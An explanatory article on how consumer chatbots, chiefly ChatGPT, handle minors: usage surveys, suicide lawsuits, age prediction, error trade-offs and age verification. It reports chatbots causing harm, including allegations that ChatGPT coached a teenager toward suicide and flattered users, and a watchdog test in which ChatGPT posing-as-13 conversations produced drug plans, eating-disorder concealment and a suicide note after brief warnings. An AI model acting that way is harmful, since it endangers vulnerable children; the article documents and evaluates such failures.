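# Age prediction, parental controls and other protections for minors in consumer chatbots

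## Why chatbots began to treat minors differently

A consumer chatbot is a publicly available program that replies in ordinary language to what users type or say. The most popular is ChatGPT, which the US company OpenAI released in 2022. General assistants like ChatGPT help with homework, recipes and computer code, while other services, such as Character.AI, let users hold long conversations with invented characters. Since 2025, several chatbot companies have begun to treat minors (people under 18) differently from adults. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. In January 2026 it began rolling out software that estimates users' ages, and in August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens. By then, the families of two boys who had died by suicide had sued chatbot companies, and most American children had already tried a chatbot.

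### Who uses chatbots, and for what

The most detailed recent figures come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Common Sense Media is a US organisation that studies and campaigns on children's use of media, and runs the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products. The figures come from a sample survey, although Common Sense Media calls it a census. The polling firm SSRS questioned 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in the United States between March 18 and 26, 2026. Of these, 67% had used a chatbot. The share rose from 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds to 71% at 13 to 15 and 77% at 16 and 17. When SSRS asked which AI product they used most, 40% named ChatGPT and 24% named one of Google's.

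Teenagers gave similar answers to the Pew Research Center, another US survey organisation. Duffy's *Nearly a third of American teens interact with AI chatbots daily* reported that nearly 70% had used a chatbot at least once.

Common Sense Media also asked what children did with AI. The percentages below are shares of the children who had used any kind of AI, including AI summaries in search results, so they do not describe chatbot users alone.

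| Use | All, 9–17 | 9–12 | 13–15 | 16–17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entertainment or fun | 89% | 91% | 84% | 91% |
| Schoolwork or homework | 85% | 74% | 91% | 94% |
| Making images, stories, music or apps | 75% | 74% | 77% | 74% |
| Information or advice on health or body | 57% | 42% | 60% | 75% |
| Advice on decisions about the future | 49% | 36% | 54% | 64% |
| Practising conversations or social skills | 40% | 35% | 40% | 50% |
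| Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% | 29% | 39% | 48% |

Estimates of how many minors turn to chatbots for company or comfort depend heavily on the wording of the question, and the figures here do not all measure the same thing. The 37% in the last row is about a third of all the children in the sample. The Institute for Family Studies, a US research group, cites a Pew survey in which only 12% of teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) cites an earlier Common Sense Media study in which more than 70% of US teenagers had turned to chatbots for companionship.

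Whom a child would approach first is probably a better guide to reliance. In the 2026 survey, 56% of children said they would go to a trusted adult about feelings or personal problems, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. The chatbot figure was 14% among children who often feel lonely and 16% among those who rate their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10.

### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. She alleged that her son killed himself shortly after a chatbot imitating the *Game of Thrones* character Daenerys Targaryen encouraged him, according to Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother’s lawsuit over son’s suicide* (2026). Garcia also sued Google, which had hired the start-up's co-founders in 2024.

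The defence relied partly on the First Amendment, the US constitutional guarantee of free speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of the case, the judge declined to accept that argument and let most of the claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the claims can go forward. The case never went to trial, so no court has decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. On January 7, 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the settlement or, with good cause, reopen the suit. The two companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that the court documents did not disclose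 the terms, and Character Technologies declined to comment.

The second case, which is still running, concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California who took his own life after months of discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The family alleges that ChatGPT coached him. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), it also alleges that OpenAI already had technology to cut off users who asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to apply it to conversations about self-harm. The Decoder reports that the family also accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model involved, despite concerns about its safety and its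 tendency to flatter.

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but "not caused by ChatGPT", and wrote that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025). It added that Raine had told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI's legal defences include misuse and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (Lawler, 2025). The misuse defence rests on OpenAI's terms, which barred teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. Section 230 is a US statute that shields online services from liability for content that others supply.

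OpenAI could cite the 100 referrals as evidence that ChatGPT did not simply ignore the danger, and the family could cite them as evidence that over a hundred prompts to seek help did not bring any adult into the conversation. OpenAI objects that the family quoted selected excerpts, but it filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's reading of the chats. The consent rule relied largely on users' honesty, since OpenAI did not begin to roll out automatic age prediction until January 2026.

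A California judge now handles Raine's case together with similar ones. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the plaintiffs' summary of eight of the first twelve. Only two of the eight concern minors, Raine and a 17-year-old named Lacey. The adults who died were 23, 26 and 48. Protections limited to under-18s would not have helped them, which is a reason to be careful about treating this litigation as only about minors.

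By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). An important question is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families maintain, or a service, as OpenAI maintains, because strict liability applies to products. One of the newer plaintiffs, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT drew his son into dark philosophical conversations and failed to end them when the boy asked whether he should kill himself. If that account is right, the exchanges took place after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and announced age prediction. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026.

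### The 2025 watchdog test

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that monitors online harms, published a test of ChatGPT in August 2025, the month the Raines sued. Researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked for things that a vulnerable child might ask for (Fortune, 2025). ChatGPT told them how to get drunk and high, explained how to conceal an eating disorder, and wrote a suicide letter to the supposed child's parents when asked. Ortutay notes that it typically warned against the risky behaviour before giving detailed, personalised plans for drug use, very low-calorie diets or self-injury.

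The pairing of warnings with compliance suggests that the model often recognised a dangerous subject and helped anyway, so better detection alone would not have solved the problem. The researchers were adults looking for failures, so the test shows that ChatGPT could produce such answers, but not how often real 13-year-olds ask for them or act on them. The test also came a month before the first parental controls and a year before ChatGPT for Teens, and OpenAI has since changed the product.

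Fortune's article describes another study from the same period, on how chatbots respond to suicidal thoughts. A different limitation, acknowledged in the study, is that it did not test conversations of several turns, which are common among young people who treat a chatbot as a companion. Short tests may therefore miss problems that develop slowly, and the Raine family's complaint concerns months of conversation.

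### What the evidence can show about harm and benefit

It is still largely unclear whether chatbots harm minors and, if so, how many. Heavy use might displace sleep, schoolwork or friends, and a system that is always available and inclined to agree could encourage dependence or reinforce bad ideas. These mechanisms are plausible, but no kind of evidence so far measures the harm itself.

A Common Sense Media survey found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Average happiness was 7.9 out of 10 among daily users and 8.5 among children who never used AI. That gap is modest, and more than 80% of the children, daily users included, rated themselves at 7 or above. Lonely children may seek out AI, heavy use may make children lonelier, or something else, such as trouble at home or at school,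 may cause both. Common Sense Media warns that a single survey cannot separate these explanations.

In the same survey, 17% of the children who had used chatbots recalled one producing something they felt was not OK or not meant for someone their age. Only a third of that group told a trusted adult. The true rate of unsuitable output could be higher or lower than 17%, because a child's sense of what is "not OK" is an imprecise measure and children may not recognise some kinds of harmful advice.

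Product tests like the one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate examine a chatbot's replies directly. A tester can send the same message before and after a change to the chatbot and compare the replies, so these tests are the best available way to check whether a safeguard works as advertised. But they cannot show that any child was harmed, or that a better score prevents harm.

In individual cases, chat logs can show in detail what a child and a chatbot wrote to each other over weeks, and a court can compel a company to hand them over. But nobody can observe what would have happened to the same child without the chatbot, which is why the argument in Raine over earlier suicidal thoughts matters so much. Even a verdict for the family would settle responsibility for only one death, and would not establish how often chatbots harm minors.

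To learn whether heavy chatbot use affects young people's state of mind, researchers would need to follow the same children over time, record their state of mind before heavy use began, and compare them with similar children who did not become heavy users. Randomly assigning children to different versions of a product would give stronger evidence. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey, but with new children each year, so it will track trends in the population rather than changes in individuals. Effects on suicide are harder to study because deaths at these ages are too rare for a sample of 1,204 to show even a large change in the rate.

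The evidence of benefit has much the same weaknesses. Children report using AI to study, make things and rehearse difficult conversations, but these reports do not show that they learn more or feel better as a result. About half expect AI's effect on their lives in the next few years to be an even mix of positive and negative, while 26% expect it to be mostly positive and 14% mostly negative. Of those who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support. Chatbots did not necessarily fail the other 61%, because many such conversations would not have called for a referral.

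Chatbots may matter most to children who have nobody else to ask. Vilcarino (2026), in *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics*, reports on a separate annual survey in which many young people turned to chatbots for guidance after confusing or harmful experiences online, some of them sexual. The guidance may have been poor, but a company that shuts minors out removes this outlet along with the risks, which would hurt some of the isolated children it means to protect.

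### Establishing age, and what follows from it

Before an operator, the company that makes a chatbot available to users, can treat minors differently, it has to know or guess who they are. Age assurance is the general name for any method of establishing a user's age or age range. The main methods, from the least strict to the strictest, are these:

| Method | What the operator relies on | What the user gives up |
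| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-declaration | An age or birth date that the user states and nobody checks | Almost nothing |
| Age prediction | Software's guess, from account data and behaviour, whether the user is under 18 | Analysis of activity and sometimes of conversations |
| Facial age estimation | Software's estimate of age from an image of the face, without identifying the person | An image of the face |
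| Age verification | A reliable record, usually a government identity document | Proof of identity, as a rule |

An age signal is an age range that a phone's operating system or app store passes to an app. It has no fixed place in this order because it is only as reliable as the method the phone or store company used to obtain the age. The signal may be very good if a parent entered the child's true birth date when setting up the phone, but if the child entered a false one, every app on the phone receives the same wrong information.

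Any of these methods can make two kinds of error. A missed minor is a person under 18 whom the system treats as an adult. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), test accounts registered as adults kept the adult version even after testers wrote that they were 13. A misflagged adult is a person of 18 or over whom the system treats as a minor, and who loses functions or has to provide a photograph or document to get them back.

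An operator that uses age prediction can usually miss fewer minors only by misflagging more adults, and vice versa. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its software correctly flags 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It then misses 10,000 minors and misflags 45,000 adults. One in three accounts placed in the teenage version belongs to an adult, even though the software classifies at least 90% of each group correctly. If the operator requires stronger evidence before flagging an account, fewer adults will have to prove their age, but more minors will be missed. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds wherever adults greatly outnumber minors, so a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how a system treats either group.

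Sorting users by age is one of four responses that companies and lawmakers have adopted. It protects minors only if the operator acts on the result.

Some operators offer linked accounts, which connect a minor's account to a parent's so that the parent can manage certain settings. The operator may also send a parental alert when it detects signs of serious danger. Parents can then learn about the kind of danger that no adult knew about in the conversations at issue in Raine. These protections depend on a parent who is willing to take part and safe to tell, and in ChatGPT the teenager must also agree to the link.

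An operator can also change how the model behaves with minors, for instance by having it refuse sexual role-play, avoid language that implies it has feelings, or direct users in crisis to a hotline or other emergency help. These changes don't require a parent's cooperation, but they do require the model to follow its instructions reliably, including late in a long conversation.

The bluntest response is to exclude minors from a service or from one of its functions. The operator then does not have to make that service or function suitable for a 14-year-old, but the protection depends entirely on the age check. A minor whom the check misses can use a product designed for adults, and an adult mistaken for a minor loses access until the operator accepts further proof of age.

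## How ChatGPT predicts a user's age

ChatGPT uses age prediction to find minors who have not given their true age. OpenAI set out the plan in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) on September 16, 2025, three weeks after the Raine family sued. It began the rollout on January 20, 2026, announcing it in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The age-assurance industry usually calls this method age inference. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* groups it with YouTube's software for finding minors.

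### From sign-up to the teen version

The process begins with the age a user states when signing up. OpenAI intends ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over. Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 goes directly into ChatGPT for Teens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Prediction therefore matters most for accounts registered with an adult age, some of which belong to minors who entered a false birth date.

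For those accounts the software uses records that build up over time. In January OpenAI named four signals: the stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, and patterns of use over time. The current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* (about October 23, 2026), also mentions the general topics a user talks about. The page already listed topics on October 7, when 凤凰网's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026) described an update to it.

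The longer list may only be a fuller disclosure, so it does not prove that OpenAI started using topics in the autumn. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, which covers the January rollout, already mentions occasional analysis of language.

OpenAI doesn't say how much each signal counts, but it is easy to see why they would help predict age. Someone who was at least 13 when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 is at least 17 now, so a very old account is unlikely to belong to a young teenager. A user who goes quiet during school hours and asks about ninth-grade algebra in the evening is probably a student. But each signal also fits some adults. For example, a maths teacher or a parent helping with homework may ask about the same algebra.

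The software uses these signals to estimate whether the user is under 18. OpenAI doesn't describe any way of telling a 10-year-old from a 16-year-old, although more than half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot. A younger child flagged by the software would apparently get a version designed for teenagers.

If ChatGPT estimates that a user is under 18, it automatically switches the account to the teen version. The account shows no advertisements, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. An adult who ignores both can keep using ChatGPT, but with the teen protections in place.

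OpenAI repeats the prediction, so an account that has had the adult version for years can still be switched to the version for minors. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user proves their age through Persona, an outside company that checks a selfie or an identity document. This spares adults from being flagged again, but it also means age prediction will not detect a teenager using a parent's verified account.

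| | Announcement, January 20, 2026 | Help page, about October 23, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signals | Stated age, account age, times of day, patterns of use | Account age, times of day, patterns of use, general topics |
| Repeated predictions | Not described | Can move an account out of the adult version |
| Notice to the user | Users can check their settings | Email and a prompt in ChatGPT |
| Way to correct a mistake | Selfie | Selfie, identity document or both, depending on the country |
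| Prediction after verification | Not described | Ends |
| Rule for doubtful cases | Teen protections apply | Not described |
| European Union | Rollout "in the coming weeks" | No date given |

In August, seven months after the launch, Notebookcheck found OpenAI still promising on its help page that age prediction would reach the European Union "in the coming weeks". OpenAI has since removed that phrase but has not announced on the page that the European rollout is complete.

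OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* also describes a gradual rollout of automatic moves from the teen version to the adult one. The user and any parent with a linked account get about a week's notice, and the link then ends. If ChatGPT wrongly concludes that a 16-year-old has turned 18, the teenager can keep the protections by verifying their age, but a parent cannot do it for them. The teenager may prefer the adult version, and so have less reason to correct the mistake than an adult wrongly placed in the teen version.

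### Where to set the threshold

Software of this kind normally gives each account a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which it treats the user as a minor. With a lower threshold, weaker evidence is enough to flag an account. OpenAI has not disclosed its threshold.

How many of the flagged accounts really belong to minors depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of all accounts that belong to minors, *s* the share of minors whom the software catches, and *f* the share of adults whom it misflags. Correctly flagged minors then make up *sp* of all accounts, and misflagged adults make up *f*(1 − *p*). The share of flagged accounts that belong to minors is

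*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With the invented rates used earlier (*p* = 10%, *s* = 90% and *f* = 5%), this comes to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or two thirds, and adults account for the remaining third.

The table below adds a more lenient and a stricter threshold for the same imaginary software. All the rates are assumptions, roughly what would result if the scores of minors and adults formed two overlapping bell curves of the same width and the operator moved the threshold.

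| Assumed threshold | Minors caught (*s*) | Adults misflagged (*f*) | Minors missed, per billion users | Adults misflagged, per billion users | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 80% | 2% | 20 million | 18 million | 18% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 10 million | 45 million | 33% |
| Strict | 97% | 15% | 3 million | 135 million | 58% |

Going from the middle threshold to the strict one protects 7 million more minors and puts 90 million more adults in the teen version. Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose missing a minor is *k* times as bad as misflagging an adult, and the software estimates a probability *q* that a user is a minor. Leaving the account alone has an expected harm of *qk*, and flagging it has an expected harm of 1 − *q*, so flagging is better when *q* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). If missing a minor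 is nine times as bad, the operator should flag any account with more than a 10% chance of belonging to a minor.

OpenAI has described its preference only in words. Its September 2025 plan promised to "default to the under-18 experience" when the company was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information, and OpenAI repeated the promise in January. Taken literally, this would put almost every new account in the teen version until the user had built up some history. OpenAI doesn't seem to apply it that strictly, since accounts that the Youth AI Safety Institute registered as adults' stayed in the adult version after testers wrote that they were 13.

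Like a stricter threshold, repeated predictions can catch more minors but also misflag more adults. If each check had an independent 1% chance of misflagging a given adult, 11% of adults would be misflagged at least once in twelve checks. The true increase would be smaller because the same person's habits affect every check, so the results aren't independent. Even so, a low error rate per check can add up to a noticeable one over a year.

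### The shelved adult mode and the reported error rates

Neither the January announcement nor the help page contains an error rate. OpenAI conceded in September 2025 that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age". The only figures for ChatGPT come from press reports in March 2026 about a feature that OpenAI never released.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for adults. This "adult mode" was to be limited to text. It depended on age prediction to keep minors out, so the error rate mattered more. A minor whom the software failed to identify would have access to sexual conversations as well as the ordinary version of ChatGPT.

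OpenAI planned to release ChatGPT's erotic mode in December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. In January 2026 it briefed its council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight outside experts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, the members unanimously objected to the plan. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors to find ways around the protections.

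The *Journal* also reported that at one point the software misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites this rate alongside the roughly 100 million under-18s who were using ChatGPT every week. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of 12 million misclassified minors. The number would be lower if the 12% describes only the software's predictions, because minors who truthfully state an age under 18 get the teen version regardless. It might be higher if the test accounts were easier to classify than real ones. OpenAI told the *Journal* that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would be completely foolproof.

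The *Financial Times* published a second set of figures later that month. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* gives the error rate the newspaper reported as more than 10%. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives it as about 10% in internal testing and interprets this as one in ten users.

An error rate for all users is much less informative than the *Journal's* error rate for minors. If a tenth of users are minors, software that labelled everybody an adult would be wrong about only one user in ten, yet it would miss every minor. The two publications may well be describing the same test, in which case The Next Web's reading is mistaken, but this is unclear from their reports.

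None of the reports gives a separate rate for adults misflagged as minors, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out what share of the accounts in the teen version belong to minors. Suppose again that a tenth of users are minors and that the software catches 88% of them, as the *Journal's* figure implies. If it misflags 1% of adults, minors hold 91% of the flagged accounts. If it misflags 5%, they hold 66%, and if it misflags 10%, they hold just under half.

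OpenAI put the adult mode on hold indefinitely in late March 2026, only partly because of age prediction. The Next Web reports that models trained to avoid sexual content were hard to retrain, and that the retrained ones also produced illegal scenarios. Some employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission, and investors saw little profit in it compared with the risk to the company's reputation. OpenAI wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment first, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). There was still no launch date in early September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

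The March figures are about nine months old, and OpenAI has been adjusting the software since its launch, so the current error rate could be considerably better.

Public evidence about adults misclassified as minors is anecdotal. TechRadar collected complaints from adults, including paying subscribers, whom ChatGPT had placed in the teen version. On Reddit, one user called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel their subscription if asked for one. These complaints show that the system misclassifies some adults but not how often, since adults it classifies correctly have no reason to complain.

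OpenAI could publish better numbers on age prediction errors. Every adult who verifies their age through Persona to leave the teen version was wrongly placed there, so counting them would give a minimum for this kind of error. The full number is higher, because some adults will not bother to verify and others will refuse to hand over a photograph. Missed minors are harder to count because they have no reason to come forward. To estimate their number, OpenAI would need reliable ages for the people behind a random sample of accounts in the adult version.

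### Research on guessing age from words, voice and movement

*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the academic study closest to ChatGPT's situation. The team, at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, tried to recognise minors from the text of a conversation alone, without account data.

The researchers built a test set of 1,665 Chinese conversations written by language models, half portraying minors and half portraying adults. Nobody in the conversations directly states an age or school stage. The models started from anonymised requests for help and from textbook and exam topics. The researchers chose adults who would be easy to mistake for minors, such as university students and young adults with problems similar to a teenager's.

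Their best system combines a set of rules with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller language models. The model must quote the words it bases its decision on and establish that they concern the user now, not the user's child or past. It also gets up to three similar conversations for comparison. If the evidence is insufficient, the system treats the user as an adult, which is the opposite of the default OpenAI promised.

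Zhang and colleagues report precision (the share of flagged users who are minors) and recall (the share of minors caught). The rates below of misflagged adults follow from those two numbers. The last column applies the formula given earlier to a service where a tenth of users are minors.

| Method | Minors missed | Adults misflagged | Minors' share of flagged accounts, if 10% of users are minors |
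| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 10% | 6% | 62% |
| Full system without comparison cases and other context | 8% | 14% | 42% |
| Same language model with a plain instruction | 12% | 18% | 35% |
| Content-safety model retrained for the task | 47% | 6% | 49% |
| Small language model trained for the task | 36% | 31% | 19% |

In the test, 94% of the users whom the full system flagged were minors. On a service with nine adults for every minor, this would fall to 62%, even though the software would be just as good at telling the two groups apart. A company that tests its software on equal numbers of minors and adults will therefore report a higher precision than it will get in use. The measured results in the first two rows also show the trade-off. Without the added context, the system misses slightly fewer minors but misflags more than twice as many adults.

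People find the task difficult too. Fifty non-expert adults in their twenties read 40 conversations that the researchers had selected to include many hard ones. They classified 73% correctly, but only 55% of the most ambiguous ones, little better than chance.

These rates are not reliable estimates for ChatGPT. OpenAI can combine months of conversations with account age and hours of use, which should improve accuracy. Most adults are also easier to distinguish from teenagers than the students in the Chinese test were. But conversations written by a model may contain clearer clues to age than real ones, and many real accounts have little history. The reported 12% miss rate for ChatGPT is close to the Chinese results, but the two tests are too different for the similarity to confirm either result.

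Young children often talk to chatbots instead of typing, which removes some clues to their age and adds others. For *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) asked three audio language models to estimate the ages of children under 13 from recordings. The models judged the children to be above 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. Every model that answered judged some 5- to 11-year-olds to be over 18.

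The models were also inconsistent. Each sometimes attributed the same recording to a child under 13 and sometimes to an adult, and one gave yes-or-no answers about an age limit that contradicted its own numerical estimates. During the research, a provider replaced one of the models with a successor that refused nearly every question about age. Stewart and colleagues conclude that testing should cover the whole age-checking system, not just the model inside it. Results for one version may be a poor guide to the next, and this also applies to a product like ChatGPT, whose maker keeps adjusting the software.

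*A-GE* (2026) describes software that estimates age from fine movements instead of conversations, and decides whether a person is over or under 18 with 91.6% accuracy. Accuracy falls when the software has less data. In one comparison, it was 84% for a single three-second observation and 88% for six seconds. The software can run on an ordinary phone or in a browser, so the recordings would not have to leave the device. If the 8.4% error rate applied equally to adults and minors, about 45% of the people flagged as minors would be adults on a service where one user in ten is a minor.

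### Profiling every user or checking every document

OpenAI predicts users' ages rather than asking everyone for an identity document, which would avoid most of this guesswork. *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), published on the same day as the 2025 plan, explains why. It describes a conflict between keeping conversations private, letting adults use ChatGPT as they wish, and protecting teenagers. For teenagers, OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom. Altman calls asking for identification "a privacy compromise for adults" that is worthwhile in some cases or countries. Predicting age lets OpenAI ask only a minority of users for identification.

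With the assumed middle threshold and a billion users, at most 45 million adults would have to prove their age to get the adult version back. Under a universal check, all 900 million adults would have to do so, and those without a suitable document would be shut out, or at least left in the teen version.

Age prediction reduces privacy for all users, including the 855 million adults it would never flag. OpenAI already stores much of the information involved, so it doesn't necessarily collect more, but it uses the information for a new purpose, and most users will never notice. Biometric Update objects that the data also helps OpenAI improve the software, and OpenAI acknowledges that it learns from the rollout which signals work best.

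Using conversation topics to predict age is the hardest part to reconcile with Altman's essay, in which he argues that conversations with AI deserve the kind of protection the law gives to those with a doctor or lawyer. A broad label such as "homework" reveals much less than a transcript, but software still has to process the conversation to assign the label. OpenAI has not explained how detailed the topics are or how long it keeps them. There would be little justification for using topics if account age and hours of use worked nearly as well alone, but OpenAI has published nothing that would let anyone check whether they do.

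*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), an independent review from three German research institutions, found no clear data on how well age inference works. It rates the method as very invasive and the assurance it provides as low. One advantage it identifies is that age inference runs continuously and requires nothing from the user, whereas a document check happens once and doesn't show who uses the account afterwards.

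Lueks and colleagues explain that European data protection law requires the strength of an age check to be proportionate to the risk. Demanding documents for every online service would usually be excessive, while access to adult content can justify a stricter check. Where several methods work equally well, the European Commission's guidelines for online platforms require the least intrusive one.

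By that standard, prediction is easier to defend for ordinary ChatGPT than it would have been for the adult mode. An adult who is misflagged today loses some sensitive content and a few functions, and can get them back. With a 10% or 12% miss rate, many minors go without the teen protections, but they do not gain access to a service built around sexual content. For erotica, checking documents only for adults who wanted it would have been more reliable and would not have affected other users.

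ChatGPT has no setting to turn off age prediction. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user verifies it by giving Persona a selfie or a document, but some accounts don't yet have this option. Users can also email OpenAI to object to the profiling.

Zhang and colleagues in Beijing propose that software estimate a user's age only when a request gives it a reason to, because wider use risks unnecessary profiling. This would intrude less on adults who only ask for recipes or computer code. It would also give the software less information for its estimate, and a minor whose conversations never triggered the check would stay in the adult version.

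## Proving age with a face scan or an identity document

If ChatGPT wrongly places an adult in the teen version, they can leave it by proving their age to Persona, a company that also checks identities for businesses such as Roblox and LinkedIn. A face scan is quicker than a document check and reveals less about the person, but software can only estimate age from it.

### What Persona asks for and what it keeps

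The user starts the check from ChatGPT's settings. According to OpenAI, Persona may ask for a live selfie taken with a phone or webcam, or for a photograph of a government document such as a passport or driving licence. In some countries, including Italy, it may ask for both. Persona reads the date of birth on the document and compares the selfie with the document's photograph to check that the document belongs to the user. The document must be valid and show a full name, date of birth and photograph, but the user may cover its number.

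Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days. OpenAI never receives either, but it does receive and store a date of birth or an estimated age. In January, however, TechRadar described Persona as returning only a yes or no. OpenAI doesn't need a full date of birth to choose between two versions of ChatGPT, and a date of birth helps to identify a person if it leaks alongside a name or email address.

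Persona's customers can influence how long it keeps data. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, quotes Persona's policy for a different check, which OpenAI requires of some organisations. Under that policy, Persona destroys face data once the check is complete or within three years of the person's last interaction, depending on the customer's instructions. Users therefore have to trust the promised seven-day limit for ChatGPT's age check, and a different customer might choose a longer period.

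Because age prediction ends after verification, a 17-year-old whom Persona takes for an adult is likely to keep the adult version.

### How software estimates age from a face

*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes four steps. Software first finds the face in the image, then checks that a living person is in front of the camera rather than a photograph or a recording. A neural network trained on pictures of people of known age then estimates the person's age as a number, such as 22.4. Finally, the operator applies a rule to that number to reach a decision. The operator can delete the image immediately afterward.

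Developers usually summarise accuracy as the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which the estimates are too high or too low. If the software estimates the ages of two 17-year-olds as 20 and 15, its errors are three years and two years, so the mean absolute error is 2.5 years.

An error of two or three years in estimated age matters much more for a 17-year-old than for a 40-year-old. Operators therefore often set the cut-off higher than the legal age, and anyone estimated to be below it has to pass another check, usually with a document. Rijo reports that 25 has become the standard cut-off for a legal limit of 18.

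The effect of a buffer is easiest to see with assumed numbers. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on the person's true age, with a standard deviation of three years. The mean absolute error is then about 2.4 years, which is realistic for good software. The chance that a person of age *a* passes a cut-off of *c* is

1 − Φ((*c* − *a*) / 3),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For a person aged exactly 17 and a cut-off of 18, the fraction is 1/3 and the chance of passing is 37%. The table gives the results for other ages and cut-offs.

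| Assumed cut-off | Aged 14, passes | Aged 17, passes | Aged 20, fails | Aged 25, fails | Aged 30, fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 9% | 37% | 25% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 21 | 1% | 9% | 63% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 25 | Under 0.1% | 0.4% | 95% | 50% | 5% |

With a cut-off of 18 and no buffer, the check would let through more than a third of 17-year-olds. A cut-off of 21 reduces this to 9%, but 63% of 20-year-olds then need another way to prove their age. With a cut-off of 25, almost all 20-year-olds do. OpenAI does not state on its help page which cut-off applies to ChatGPT users who send only a selfie.

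### NIST's tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest public comparison of software that estimates age from a photograph of a face. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on about eleven million photographs from visa applications in Mexico, US arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. NIST knows the true ages, so it can break down the errors by age and, for some of the photographs, by sex and country of birth. Developers can submit new versions at any time, and NIST regularly updates the results.

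In its August 2025 tables, the lowest mean absolute error for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 1.9 years on arrest photographs to 2.6 on visa photographs. The highest error for any program was 10.5 years. On one set of visa photographs, the best result improved from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024.

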